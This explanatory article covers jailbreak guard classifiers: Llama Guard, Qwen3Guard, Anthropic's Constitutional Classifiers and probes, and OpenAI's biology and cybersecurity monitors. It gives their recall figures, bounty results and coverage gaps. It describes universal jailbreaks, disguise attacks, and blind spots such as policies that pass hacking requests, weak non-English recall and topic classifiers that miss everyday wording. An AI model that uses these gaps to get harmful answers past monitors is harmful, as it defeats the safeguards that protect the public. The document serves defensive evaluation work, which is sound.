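# Input and output classifiers against jailbreaks, and how well they cover different domains

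## What guard classifiers do and how their detection rates are measured

A guard classifier, or guard for short, is an AI model that checks what goes into or comes out of another AI model, called the protected model. Companies run guards alongside their chatbots to catch requests for seriously harmful material, such as help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and to block the answers. Since a guard only has to return a score or a verdict, it can be much smaller and cheaper to run than the protected model. Its reliability can vary widely between subjects, and a single overall detection rate does not show this variation.

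Guards exist mainly because of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, meaning a subject area such as biology or cybersecurity, so anyone who finds one can reuse it for every step of a project. The threshold for "most" varies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, requires a strategy to work on a majority of the target questions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, requires more than three quarters.

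### Why companies add guards to a model that already refuses

Developers train their chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which stops a good deal of casual misuse but not determined people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. For some kinds of request, though, experts needed 40 times as much work to jailbreak one of two models released six months apart as the other. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and estimated what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. Both sets of results are for whole systems, which combine refusal training with guards, so they can't show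 how much of the difference comes from the guards.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *POLY-GUARD* for using a separate guard. The first is that refusal training can be superficial, dealing mainly with the model's outputs and leaving it open to jailbreaks. The second is that retraining a large model takes a lot of data and computing, so it is a slow way to respond when a company changes its rules. A small guard is easier to retrain, and doing so doesn't change the chatbot.

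A guard also adds a second barrier. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, defines a successful attack on a guarded system as one that the guard lets through and that still draws a harmful answer from the model. Suppose 10% of attacks work on the model and the guard misses 10%. If the two failed independently, 1% of attacks would succeed. The real rate is probably higher, because an attacker keeps rewriting a prompt until it beats both, and a disguise that works on one may well work on the other. Still, the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that developers are adopting this strategy of stacking imperfect layers, known as defence in depth.

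### Where a guard sits in the path of a request

An input classifier checks the user's request before the model answers. It can block a request before the model uses any compute on a reply, but it has to classify the request from the text alone, and a nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin.

An output classifier reads the model's answer, often while the model is still writing it. Its advantage is that it can check whether the model actually produced anything harmful. Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so a guard that needs the complete text can flag a harmful answer only after the user has read it. Alibaba's Qwen Team found this weakness in existing open guards and set out to fix it with Qwen3Guard (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025).

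Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the request that led to them, so an exchange classifier reads the two together. The version Cunningham and colleagues describe first assesses the request, then checks the exchange repeatedly as the model adds to its answer.

Any of these guards can be a separate language model, but a linear probe takes less compute. It uses the protected model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes as it handles text, and combines them into a score using a learned weight for each. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

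A cascade checks everything with a guard that uses little compute and passes suspicious cases to a guard that uses more, which makes the final decision. A flag at the first stage only triggers a second check, so many false alarms are acceptable there.

### How developers make a guard

Guards grew out of filters for abusive comments. In 2017 Google's Jigsaw unit launched one such filter, Perspective API, which scored short texts for toxicity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day of service. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to judge both users' prompts and chatbots' answers.

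Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, give three reasons for not reusing the older tools: each enforced one fixed policy, outsiders could not retrain them, and none treated a user's request and a chatbot's answer as separate problems. Their method is simple, and later guards still use its main parts.

The first part is a written policy. Llama Guard's policy lists six categories of forbidden content: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. It also describes what counts as a violation in each category.

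Inan and colleagues built their labelled examples from the opening messages of conversations that Anthropic had published. They had a Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, the staff who test safeguards by trying to defeat them, then marked every request and reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Inan and colleagues used three quarters of the data for training and the rest for testing.

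They then fine-tuned Llama 2, an existing language model with 7 billion parameters, on these examples, meaning they continued its training on this one task. The run took 500 steps on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The finished guard takes the policy and a conversation as input and writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. The probability it assigns to that word is its score.

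Meta's dataset is much smaller than later ones. The Qwen Team used more than 1.19 million examples, many of them synthetic, meaning written by other AI models. Models with safety training rarely produce harmful answers, so the team got those from a model without it. Several models then voted on the labels, which the team checked against a smaller set labelled by people. The team also paired harmful questions with similarly worded harmless ones, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard would not learn to treat "how to make" as a sign of danger.

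Real examples are hard to collect because harmful requests are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At those rates, 10,000 random prompts would contain about four examples of self-harm and one or two hateful threats. OpenAI therefore used the current version of its guard to select prompts that it flagged as likely harmful or could not classify confidently, and sent those to labellers along with a random sample. This found up to 22 times more harmful examples than random sampling alone.

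A guard flags text that scores above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless requests. Developers often set it by limiting how many harmless requests are flagged. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the classifiers withstood attack. The mix of training data also affects strictness. When the Qwen Team doubled the proportion of safe examples, its guard began to pass some borderline cases that it had previously labeled unsafe.

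### Recall, false positives and precision

To measure a guard, testers run it on items that people have already labelled and count four outcomes. True positives (TP) are harmful items that the guard flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it lets through. The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

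- Recall, or detection rate = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of harmful items that the guard flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN). This is the share of harmless items that the guard flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of flags that are correct.
- F1 score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This combines the two into one number, which is low if either of them is low.

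If a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, a guard with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would catch about 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The guard catches 90 harmful requests and misses 10. It also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 90 / 1,090, or about 8%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag does. If a flag only blocks one answer, the guard wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, which a company may accept. Closing accounts based on these flags would be very hard to defend, because roughly eleven in twelve are for harmless requests.

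This guard's F1 score on the million requests is about 0.15. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it would score about 0.95 on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Many published test sets have a far higher share of harmful requests than real traffic, so their precision and F1 figures don't apply to a live service. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common harm is, so they are safer to compare, provided the requests are similar. Plain accuracy is the least useful measure here, since a guard that never flags anything would classify 99.99% of these requests correctly.

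In a live service, nobody has labelled the requests as harmful or harmless, so companies often report a flag rate or refusal rate, which is the share of all requests that the guard stops. In the example, this rate is 0.109%. It is very close to the false-positive rate because nearly all requests are harmless, so it is almost no use for estimating recall.

In jailbreak tests, Wang and colleagues separate the share of attacks that get past the guard from the share that succeed against the whole system. A system can have a low attack success rate even if its guard has poor recall, provided the protected model refuses most of the attacks the guard misses.

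All of these numbers also depend on whose labels the testers use. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On Aegis, a public set of prompts, the largest version had an F1 score of 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set the order reversed, with the same model scoring 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The Qwen Team's explanation is that the people who labelled Aegis applied a stricter policy than OpenAI did.

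### What an average can hide

Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful prompts, 900 from a domain where the guard's recall is 95% and 100 from a domain where it is 30%. The guard catches 855 of the first group and 30 of the second, for an overall recall of 88.5%. A reader who sees only that number would think the guard is fairly good, although an attacker working in the second domain would get seven out of ten harmful prompts past it. Averaging the two domains with equal weight would give 62.5%, which is a better warning but still doesn't match the recall in either domain.

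Gaps of this size do occur: Kang and colleagues measured the first Llama Guard's recall at 46.7% in cybersecurity and 6.4% in law.

### Why coverage depends on the training data

Coverage means the range of subjects, vocabulary, wording and formats on which a guard works reliably. A guard learns to separate harmful examples from harmless ones instead of following a programmed definition of harm, and it can use any feature that distinguishes them, including features unrelated to harm. An early version of OpenAI's moderation model rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, presumably because such phrases had appeared mostly in hateful text. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 constructed examples that applied the same negative sentences to groups of people and to objects. The model's score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect, so it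 still made many errors.

The most direct test of this problem is in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026). Fomin trained linear probes on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, covering jailbreaks, openly harmful requests, hidden instructions aimed at AI agents, and ordinary harmless text. The usual way to test such a probe is on new prompts from the datasets it was trained on. Fomin also tested probes on datasets left entirely out of training. Compared with the usual test, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on a third.

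Several of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could score well just by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin is cautious about blaming such shortcuts for the gap, however. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts made almost no difference, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. The study also covers simple probes more thoroughly than large fine-tuned guards. The overall drop of 8.4 points (on a measure of how well the probe ranks malicious prompts above harmless ones) is a misleading average. It understates the problem because harmless datasets that the probe handled almost perfectly pulled the figure down.

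Detection rates can fall further for fine-tuned guards. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public test sets but only 33.8% of 145 prompts that the researchers wrote themselves. The second set is small, but a 57-point difference is too large to be due to chance. Part of the difference may be because the new prompts were harder, since they put harmful requests in a context while the public ones were blunt. Language can matter just as much. On a multilingual test set, the Qwen Team measured an F1 score of 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic for WildGuard, another open guard.

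More examples help, but their number doesn't reliably predict how well a guard will do. Llama Guard's data had 3,915 prompts about criminal planning, 166 about illegal weapons and 89 about self-harm. On the test portion, Inan and colleagues report scores of 0.927 for criminal planning, 0.798 for weapons and 0.842 for self-harm, where 1 is perfect. Self-harm scored higher than weapons with just over half as many examples, but each of these two categories had only a few dozen test prompts, so their order is weak evidence.

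A guard's coverage can have several kinds of gaps. A subject gap occurs when the training examples contain little or nothing from a field, as when a guard trained mostly on violence and hate speech receives a request about insider trading. A vocabulary gap can occur within a familiar subject when the request uses technical terms, slang or a language that the examples lacked. A wording gap occurs when the training examples cover the harmful purpose, but the request states it indirectly or gives it a respectable setting. Length and format gaps occur when a guard trained on short single questions has to classify long documents, code or conversations with many turns. A policy gap occurs when a guard lets something through because its makers never prohibited it or defined the prohibited content differently.

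## Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related requests

Anthropic trains Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Llama Guard covers six kinds of harm, but Anthropic focused on this one because it worried that a chatbot could guide a novice through work that normally needs an expert. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt most of the system a year later.

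Both teams concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a process in which every step has to succeed. They assume that an attacker using an unguarded chatbot has a 95% chance of success at each step. With the guards, they assume that the attacker gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one the other 40%. A half-detailed answer gives only a 50% chance of success. The average chance per step falls only to 77%, but the typical chance of finishing 50 steps falls about 100,000-fold. This figure isn't an estimate of real risk, because the model treats the steps as independent and ignores retries after a failure, but it helps explain why a guard that lets some answers through could still be worth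 having.

### From a written constitution to a trained guard

The constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language, with a harmful part and a harmless part. The published example covers chemical weapons. Its harmful part forbids help with acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and with getting around controls on their sale. The harmless part is much longer and lists what the classifier should let through: ordinary chemistry, such as cleaning products and school experiments, harmless requests on other subjects, and even harmful requests on other subjects, such as building a bomb.

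Anthropic then uses a "helpful-only" language model, one without the training that makes a chatbot refuse, to turn the rules into examples. The model writes requests for every category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals.

The next step varies the examples without changing their meaning. Software translates them, paraphrases them, alters the standing instructions that come before a conversation, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes. This lets the guard detect the subjects listed in the constitution across a wider range of languages and wordings. For the first version of the guard, Anthropic also had a model invent new attacks. These attacks and a similar number of harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects (such as whether international law bans chemical weapons) made up less than 2% of the training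 data.

Finally, Anthropic fine-tunes two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and predicts a verdict as its next word, much as Llama Guard does. The output classifier gives a score after every token of the answer, so the system can stop the answer partway through. The training labels cover only complete answers, so the output classifier has to learn to predict from the opening whether the whole answer will be harmful. If z_t is its raw score after token t, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1, the prediction during training is:

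p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · (the highest σ(z) so far)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Early on, each token contributes its own training signal, which keeps training stable. Later, the highest score so far determines the prediction. This matches how the classifier is used, since it can't reverse its decision once it has stopped an answer.

### The 2025 tests

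Sharma and colleagues ran their largest human test on a prototype with a CBRN constitution. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, and 183 actively participated. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. The team estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

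Another language model graded the answers against a list of key facts drawn from the helpful-only model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the helpful-only model's typical answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five. Some of these successes were less serious than they looked, because participants often asked a much more innocent question or drew out a very long answer that happened to mention enough of the listed facts.

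The prototype was far too strict to release, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Protection was also uneven within the domain. Jailbreaks worked on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in more than thirty, so a different choice of ten questions could have given a noticeably different result.

To see what each part of the system contributed, the team replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts. With only Claude's refusal training, 14% of these attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 14% figure is low partly because many participants had already softened their questions to get past the safeguards.

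The better-known result is for a later guard that covers only chemical weapons. The team combined known jailbreak techniques, new ones and changes of wording into thousands of attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions, and kept only those that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement gives the number as 10,000. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the guards and 4.4% of the time with them. The guards increased the computing required by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

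An output classifier can also stop an answer too late. In a separate check, Sharma and colleagues cut off 10,000 answers at the point where the output classifier would have stopped them, and 117 already contained harmful information.

A guard that stopped more than 95% of a large set of prepared attacks lasted less than a week against motivated people, who could adapt their attacks to it. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one, and Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in all. The challenge was easier than a real attack in that an automatic grader told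 people at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the guard unchanged all week, though it could have patched a live service.

### Changing the constitution changes what the guard catches

When Sharma and colleagues retrained the chemical-weapons guard without the examples generated from the harmless half of the constitution, it caught far fewer attacks at the same limit on false positives. Putting them back improved robustness by more than 40%. Harmless examples help because a guard that can't distinguish a chemistry lesson from a weapons recipe gives both high scores. The developer then has to raise the threshold to let the lesson through, which also lets some attacks through. Removing any one of the three groups of harmless examples also made the guards worse, even though two of the groups have nothing to do with chemistry.

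The remaining false alarms were concentrated on topics close to the forbidden subject. On chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of requests that Claude had been willing to answer, about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which is written for experts. At a fixed level of robustness, larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues think the mistakes come mostly from limited ability. A small model may have too little knowledge of chemistry to classify a harmless advanced question correctly.

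Broader coverage also seems to lead to more refusals. With the same improved method, a classifier trained on the wider CBRN constitution refused about 1.74% of production traffic. The two refusal rates may not be exactly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that each added subject brings its own borderline cases.

The team got its best classifiers by starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. Starting from a finished chatbot gave worse results, probably because the chatbot had already learned a broader idea of harm. For instance, it might treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, even though the constitution forbids only chemical weapons.

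Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a guard that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff later rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the guard. Biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The new guard still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers dual use. Anthropic says it checked that the guard still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't give recall before and after the change, so it is unclear whether the new guard misses more of them.

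### Checking the answer together with the request

The first system used one classifier that checked only requests and another that checked only answers, so an answer could pass if its harmful meaning was clear only from the request. But attacks that rely on disguise make the model worse at its task, which makes its answers less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried the team because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

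Their remedy was the exchange classifier. The team built it by giving the existing input classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, the answer to read as well, with no special training. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model now checked the answers instead of a smaller one.

A two-stage cascade reduced the compute needed. The team trained a first-stage classifier about a third the size of the second and set its threshold low, so that it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, running the small one on all traffic takes about 0.33 and running the large one on a tenth of it takes 0.10. The total is 0.43, more than three quarters of it from the small model. With newer models and more efficient software, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single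 exchange classifier. Most of the remaining compute went to screening all traffic once, and a linear probe can nearly eliminate that part.

### How the linear probe works

Cunningham and colleagues collect the protected model's activations from every layer at token t into one long list, ψ_t. The probe's score is the weighted sum of this list plus a constant b, and σ turns the score into a probability:

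- z_t = W · ψ_t + b
- p_t = σ(z_t)

Here W stands for all the learned weights. They are difficult to train because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin identically and only one later turns harmful. That one is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless", so ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

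The team made two changes. The first is smoothing, which replaces each score with the average of the last M scores:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

Anthropic's probe averages its scores over a window of 16 tokens (M = 16). If one token scores 10 and the other fifteen score −4, the average is about −3.1, which still counts as harmless. A single odd token like this can't trigger a flag, but a harmful passage that keeps scoring high can. The probe performed worse with much longer windows.

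The second change is to the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The probe pays an ordinary classification penalty at each token, but the tokens no longer count equally:

- Loss = the sum over all t of w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))
- w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / (the sum over all s of exp(z̄_s / τ))

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the true label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the team used τ = 1.

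In an exchange with just three smoothed scores, −4, −4 and 3, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. If the exchange is harmful, the low scores on its opening add almost nothing to the penalty, so the probe can give a harmless opening low scores. If the exchange is harmless, the one high score dominates, and the penalty is about 3.0, compared with 1.0 if all three tokens counted equally. A false alarm at any point should carry a large penalty, because in a live chat a single flag ends the answer.

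In use, the probe keeps a running average of its scores that gives recent tokens more weight. It has to store only one number, whereas a true 16-token average would need the last 16 scores.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, all by people whose work was not in the training data. The version that used every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving out either smoothing or weighting made it worse, and leaving out both made it worse still. But the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

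### Why the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes

Two text classifiers trained on the same examples tend to have difficulty with the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked the red-teaming exchanges by how suspicious they were. The two text classifiers' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's ranking was to the larger text classifier's, even though all three were trained on similar data.

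The likely reason is that they work from different evidence. A text classifier has to work out for itself what a disguised passage means. The protected model also has to work this out to give a useful answer, and some of that work may show in its activations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that attackers can manipulate a model's final answer more easily than its internal activations. Both explanations are plausible, but the ranking comparison tests neither and shows only that the guards disagree in useful ways.

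The final system combines the two scores before making a decision:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.2, so a strongly harmful score from one can outweigh a mildly harmless score from the other. In the laboratory test, this kind of mixture beat either guard alone and a pair of text classifiers. The team chose the best mixing weights on the same data used to report the result, which normally makes a system look better than it is. This probably matters little here, since equal weights worked nearly as well.

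The text classifier runs only when the probe's score passes a first threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic. This saves a lot of computation, but the text classifier can't catch anything the probe scores below that threshold. OpenAI's two-stage guards also depend on their first stage, but that stage checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic, while Anthropic's probe looks directly for harmful exchanges.

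### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues had human red teamers test four systems: a new implementation of the 2025 pair, the single exchange classifier, the cascade of two text classifiers, and the final system with the probe. The testers tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. The team counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

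| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

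The final system costs about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in robustness is much less certain. If the first two systems were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a gap at least as favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. For the first and last systems, the figure is about 15%. We can't tell from these numbers whether the last two systems differ. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design, and chance would produce that gap less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break. But the calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats attempts as independent, when one skilled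 tester may make thousands of attempts and find several of the vulnerabilities.

The test conditions also changed. For the third and fourth systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading guides, raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Free access replaced limited credits, so testers could make more unsuccessful attempts, which would lower the rate per attempt. Better guidance and a larger prize would tend to raise it. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

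Keeping the questions fixed would remove one of these problems. In an October 2026 progress update, Anthropic describes an automated red-teaming system, which it compared with its human bounties on the same eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak against the final system, meaning one that gets sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. However, the single vulnerability found in that system got answers to at least six of the eight, so it counts as universal under the definition at the start of their paper, which requires only a majority. By the stricter standard, testers found four universal jailbreaks against the first system, after 27 hours of work on average, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

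Bounty participants found none against the third system, but expert testers working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is probably the most important qualification to the comparison, because it shows that a bounty can find nothing because of the limits of its participants. The paper reports no similar expert result for the fourth system, so it's hard to know whether the probe would have stopped expert testers.

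### Two refusal rates for the older design

The refusal rate for the older design appears as 0.38% in some places and 0.073% in others because the figures describe two different guards. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured on 5,000 conversations with their chemical-weapons guard. The 0.073% is the share of live traffic that the 2026 re-implementation, which used a CBRN constitution, refused in its first week.

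Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is an 87% drop, which is correct against the baseline of 0.38%, but the drop is about 32% against the baseline of 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long trial in December 2025, in which the guard scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations without acting on them.

### When the guard doesn't run

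A classifier protects only the conversations that pass through it. In the 2025 bounty, one participant's apparent universal jailbreak was due to a software error that kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised a flag.

A much larger gap came to light in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the risk per conversation may well have been lower. Still, detection rates measured in tests don't apply to exchanges the classifiers never checked.

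### All of the robustness results concern CBRN

Every attack in these tests was an attempt to get information related to CBRN weapons, and the fall from 86% to 4.4% applies only to chemical weapons. The results therefore don't measure how well the classifiers would catch requests for help with fraud, hacking or any other subject.

The chemical-weapons classifiers are likely to do badly on hacking, ransomware and insider trading, because the published constitution lists all three as harmless topics that the classifier should let through. A classifier that followed the constitution perfectly would have a recall of zero on them. Anthropic chose this policy gap deliberately, since separate classifiers can cover other subjects, and it has since trained one for cybersecurity.

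The method could work in other domains, because a developer can write a new constitution and generate new data from it. Sharma and colleagues present their switch from the CBRN constitution to the chemical-weapons one as evidence of this flexibility. But that switch only narrowed the subject, so it is weak evidence that the method would work in a field such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same code.

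## OpenAI's two-stage monitors for biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI uses the same guard design in biology and cybersecurity and has published recall figures for both. It introduced the design in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's launch safety report, describes a cascade of two guards. A fast topic classifier checks only whether a message is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model, called the reasoning monitor, checks whether a written policy allows it.

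The policy divides biology into three groups:

- Weaponisation is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual use is help that would meaningfully assist someone in designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if the aim is a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual use is general scientific explanation.

The monitor is meant to flag the first two groups and let the third through. Flagging a detailed answer to an honest vaccine researcher can be correct, because the policy restricts the content regardless of the user's purpose.

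In February 2026, OpenAI built a similar two-stage cascade for cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The cascade's monitor checks for high-risk dual-use work, such as agents searching for software vulnerabilities, and for harmful actions, such as stealing passwords from other people's systems. The monitor resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI that classifies text according to a policy its operator supplies.

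### Detecting a topic and detecting harm

OpenAI's first stage detects a topic, which is easier than detecting harm as Anthropic's probe does. Whether a message is about biology doesn't depend on what the user wants to do with the answer, so a small model can classify the topic, and the labels are easier to produce. OpenAI should also be able to change what it forbids by revising the second stage's policy, without retraining the first stage.

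The disadvantage of using a topic classifier first is that the second stage has more to process. A topic classifier forwards a student's homework question about cells, which a good harm classifier would not flag. In a coding product, where a lot of ordinary work involves security, the extra load could be large.

The two kinds of classifier also miss different things. A harm classifier may miss a dangerous virology question because each step looks routine. A topic classifier would pass the same question to the reasoning monitor, which could then examine it. But if the topic classifier doesn't classify a dangerous message as biology, the reasoning monitor never receives it.

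OpenAI hasn't published which features its topic classifiers use. A small, fast text classifier probably depends heavily on a field's characteristic terms, so it is more likely to miss a message written in everyday words, in a language with few training examples, or in the vocabulary of a neighbouring field. In cybersecurity, harmful programs can also be hard to detect because they can look much like ordinary code and contain few security terms.

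OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a change that may reduce this dependence. The first stage now also uses classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does, and it escalates a message if any classifier flags it. The benefit depends on how often one classifier catches a message that another misses.

### Published recall in each domain

| Domain and product | Stage | Recall | Precision |
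|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, ChatGPT agent | Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Biology, ChatGPT agent | Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex | Topic classifier | over 90% | not published |
| Cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex | Reasoning monitor, users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Cybersecurity, GPT-5.3-Codex | Reasoning monitor, model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

OpenAI tested the topic classifiers on prompts and answers that represented normal traffic, with synthetic labels for whether each was on topic. It then chose thresholds to catch at least 95% of biology content and 90% of cybersecurity content. The difference in recall therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's targets and isn't good evidence that cybersecurity content is harder to recognise.

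OpenAI tested the reasoning monitors on a much harder set of examples, which included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Experts in each field labelled every example by hand. Recall for biology falls between the two cybersecurity figures, so these results don't show a clear gap between the domains. OpenAI doesn't give the number of examples, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

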